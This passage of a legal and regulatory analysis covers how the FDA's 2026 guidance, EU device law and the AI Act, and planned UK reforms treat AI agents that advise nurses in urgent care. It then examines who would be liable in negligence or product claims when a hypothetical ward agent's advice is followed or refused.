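The FDA still regulates urgent tools after the 2026 revision, although some readers understandably concluded that it had stopped. The 2022 version treated urgency as a reason to fail the third criterion, and critics objected that Congress had written no such condition. The FDA removed most of that language on 6 January 2026. The National Law Review noticed that at least one reference remained and suggested it might be an oversight. The FDA deleted the leftover wording on 29 January, so anyone who reads only the passage on the third criterion will find no condition about urgency.

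The FDA moved the condition to the fourth criterion. Software must meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device, so a tool for urgent decisions is a device under either version. The law firm Covington also concludes that the agency's overall approach to such tools has not changed.

The revision relaxed one rule. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that recommends a single option when only one is clinically appropriate. But the software must meet all the other criteria, so a tool for urgent decisions can't benefit from this change.

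Covington points out that the FDA has never defined when a decision is "time-critical". Its examples give a rough idea:

| The FDA would regulate | The FDA would leave alone, if the software meets the other conditions |
|---|---|
| A prediction of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | A prediction of the risk of such events in the future |
| Advice on acute back pain after an injury | Advice on chronic low back pain |
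| A prediction of death in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | An estimate of the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant |

Advice that a nurse must act on within minutes clearly belongs in the left-hand column. It is less clear which column fits an agent that lists each morning which patients may deteriorate over the next three days.

The FDA's guidance is not binding, and a company may take another approach if it complies with the law. The company could argue in court that Congress said nothing about urgency. That argument would not exempt the ward agent, because the statute itself excludes software that analyses sensor signals from the exemption.

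Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), another law firm's analysis, criticises the evidence behind the urgency condition. It notes that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aerospace conference paper from 2004. The criticism of the citation is fair, but newer experiments support the concern. In one of them, the Pakistani trial, planted errors misled even doctors who had ample time, so the FDA may be too generous in exempting software because clinicians have time to check it.

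Covington also notes that the FDA did not address how the criteria apply to products built on generative AI. The guidance mentions AI only as one of several methods that software might use, so it does not specify how to treat a language model that can give different advice on the same data.

### Device law and the AI Act in the European Union

An agent sold in the European Union has to comply with two sets of rules. The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, with stricter checks in the higher classes. Its Rule 11 covers software:

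- Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.
- Software that monitors vital signs is in class IIb if changes in them could put the patient in immediate danger.

If several rules fit, the strictest applies. The ward agent monitors oxygen saturation, which puts it in class IIb at least. Class III is a serious possibility because the advice to "recheck in 30 minutes" could kill a patient with an embolism. The company could argue that the agent only asks a nurse to check, but telling the nurse when to recheck is also advice. In any of the three upper classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the device before it is sold.

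The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, and the ward agent could qualify in two ways. First, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body, as this agent does. Second, the Act lists certain uses as high-risk, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". A tool that ranks arrivals in an emergency department plainly fits that description. The ward agent is a less obvious case because its patients are already in bed, but it influences who gets help first.

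The European Commission has consulted on guidelines for deciding which systems are high-risk. According to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe responded that devices combining fixed rules with AI could face legal uncertainty. The ward agent would be such a device if fixed rules checked its advice.

The two routes matter mainly because they may have different deadlines. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month. The Commission's original proposal set the earlier date for uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and the later one for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Under that division, the ward agent would have until August 2028 as a device,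 but only until December 2027 if it also counted as triage. A company unsure which date applies should plan for the earlier one. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, so the agent is still regulated in the meantime.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires a hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

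Neither article sets a minimum time for checking advice or a minimum number of nurses. But "effectively" sets a high standard, and a hospital with too few nurses to check the advice at night would struggle to meet it.

### The United Kingdom's planned reforms

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), wants to change how it regulates medical AI, but the law has not yet changed. In September 2025, it announced the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory group with no statutory powers. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026 (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, 2026), and the government agreed on 6 October to take them all forward (Gowling WLG, *AI In Healthcare*, 2026).

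The reforms would shift attention from a single approval before sale to checks throughout a product's life, mainly because AI products change often and perform differently in different hospitals. The MHRA already supported a more adaptive approach in June, when it published the evidence gathered for the commission (MHRA, 2026).

Three of the proposals would affect the ward agent most. One is a plan, agreed in advance, that sets out which changes a company may make and their limits. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* notes that the FDA already uses such plans. A plan for the ward agent might allow the company to shorten the agent's messages after a test with nurses, but require a new review before it replaced the language model.

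techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* describes another proposal, staged authorisation, which would let promising products reach patients under controlled conditions while evidence builds. The agent might start on one ward, on day shifts only, and its use could expand if nurses kept checking its advice. This is a sensible way to get evidence that past records can't supply. It also exposes the first patients to more uncertainty, so the regulator would need to decide beforehand which results would end the trial. techUK represents technology companies, which have an interest in reaching the market sooner.

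The commission also wants to clarify when low-risk decision support is not a medical device. This would help makers of simple tools, but advice on a patient with an oxygen saturation of 81% is not low-risk.

For now, the existing device regulations apply, alongside England's clinical-safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) says the MHRA's response makes no immediate legal changes but sets ten priorities for the next year. A health bill would let ministers create a licensing system for devices. Under that system, the MHRA might assess devices itself instead of relying on outside approved bodies, but Arnold & Porter explain that later regulations would settle the details. The MHRA has opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which companies test AI devices under its supervision.

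### What the law on liability settles

Courts use older rules, some of which are clear, to decide who pays when something goes wrong. Approval to sell an agent does not decide this.

The agent can't be liable. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*. A harmed patient therefore has to claim against a person or an organisation.

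To win a negligence claim, a patient must show that somebody owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused the harm. In England, doctors and nurses meet the standard if they act as a responsible body of their profession would, as long as that practice is logically defensible. The courts set out this test in *Bolam* (1957) and *Bolitho* (1997). American states have their own versions of this test. A hospital usually has to pay for the negligence of the staff it employs, and it can also be negligent itself, for example by running a ward with too few nurses.

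A claim against the company can rest on negligence or on a defect in the product. A new EU directive requires member states to treat software as a product in defect claims if it goes on sale after 9 December 2026. A patient then has to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. English law also imposes liability without fault for defective products, but it is unsettled whether software by itself is a "product".

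In the United States, the type of FDA review a device goes through can affect a patient's right to sue its manufacturer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of devices that have passed the FDA's full approval process. Its decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) left many claims open for devices that reached the market through a lighter review based on similarity to an existing product. A patient's family might therefore have a claim against the manufacturer if the agent went through the lighter review but not if it went through full approval, even if its advice was identical.

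Courts have had little opportunity to apply these rules to AI advice in emergencies. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Emergency Medicine* (2025), the French emergency doctors Amiot and Potier describe legal precedents in this area as still emerging. They ask whether clinicians should be held responsible for following AI advice, and whether liability extends to developers and hospitals.

### Wrong advice followed, right advice refused

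Suppose the ward patient has an embolism and dies. In the first scenario, the agent says the clip is at fault and advises the nurse to wait, and the nurse does. In the second, the agent advises calling the emergency team, and the nurse refuses. The table shows the arguments a lawyer for the family might use in each scenario.

| Claim against | Wrong advice followed | Right advice refused |
|---|---|---|
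| The nurse | A careful nurse would have gone to the bed before waiting | The nurse dismissed the warning without looking at the patient |
| The hospital | It installed the agent without enough staff to check the advice | It knew that false alarms had taught staff to ignore the agent |
| The company | The agent treated an old blood pressure reading as current, or the company hid a known fault | Little, unless an unclear message or frequent false alarms led to the refusal |

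If a nurse follows an agent's wrong advice and a patient is harmed, the company that designed the agent may argue that its instructions told staff to check every recommendation. The patient's family could cite the FDA's reasoning, in its guidance, that clinicians are unlikely to have time to do this in an emergency. A court need not accept that reasoning, because the guidance concerns which products are devices, not who is liable. Even so, a company that designed an agent for emergencies would be in an awkward position if its defence relied on staff checking the advice carefully.

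Whether a nurse is justified in refusing correct advice depends largely on the reason. If the nurse reseated the probe, saw a normal reading and found the patient breathing comfortably, the refusal might well meet the professional standard even though the patient later died. It would be much harder to defend if the nurse had pressed "reject" from another room. The log would contain a correct warning in both cases, and people who know the outcome may judge the refusal too harshly.

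Proving that the delay caused the death is a separate problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 such patients survive with prompt treatment and 50 survive after a delay. Prompt treatment would have saved 20 of the 50 who die after a delay, so the chance that the delay caused any one of those 50 deaths is 40%. An English court requires more than 50%, and in *Gregg v Scott* (2005) the House of Lords refused to compensate a patient for losing a chance of recovery that was below 50%. All 50 families could therefore lose, even though the delay caused 20 of the deaths. Some American states allow compensation for a lost chance.

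If only 30 of the 100 patients survived after a delay, the result would reverse. Prompt treatment would have saved 40 of the 70 who died, or 57%. Because that is more than half, all 70 families could win, including the 30 whose relatives would have died anyway. A hospital therefore can't use the number of successful claims to judge how much harm its agent does.

### Arguments about who should pay

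In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen argue that the law protects doctors who follow standard care, even if an AI correctly recommended something else. This gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. The same incentive would encourage nurses to go to the patient's bedside whatever the agent advised, which is good for safety, but it would also discourage staff from acting on a correct but unusual recommendation. The standard of care can change, and if most hospitals came to rely on such agents, a court might one day find it careless to ignore one.

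The Mondaq article reports that between 77% and 88% of each group that answered the British national commission's call for evidence said the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. These figures measure opinion among the 761 people and organisations that chose to reply, and don't show that courts would fail to resolve a claim. techUK quotes the commission's finding that responsibility should be shared and liability should not create "excessive fear among clinicians or provider organisations".

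There is a good argument for placing more of the responsibility on companies and hospitals. A company can correct the way its agent handles old readings, and a hospital can hire another night nurse, but the nurse on duty can do neither. Removing all responsibility from clinicians, however, would give them less reason to look at the patient. A fairer arrangement would hold nurses responsible only for what they had the time and authority to do.

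The commission recommends that hospitals and companies divide their responsibilities by contract. For the ward agent, the company might agree to announce every change of language model and to pay for harm from undisclosed faults, and the hospital might agree to keep enough staff to answer alarms. Such a contract settles which of them bears the cost, but it does not bind the patient, who can still claim against either.

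Good records would help in both versions of the ward case. The hospital could store the agent's message and version, along with the age of each reading, and let the nurse add a short note such as "clip reseated, 96%, breathing normally". A nurse who had checked the patient would then have evidence of the check. If the nurse had no time to write the note, or to make the check, the alarm times and staffing rota could help show why.
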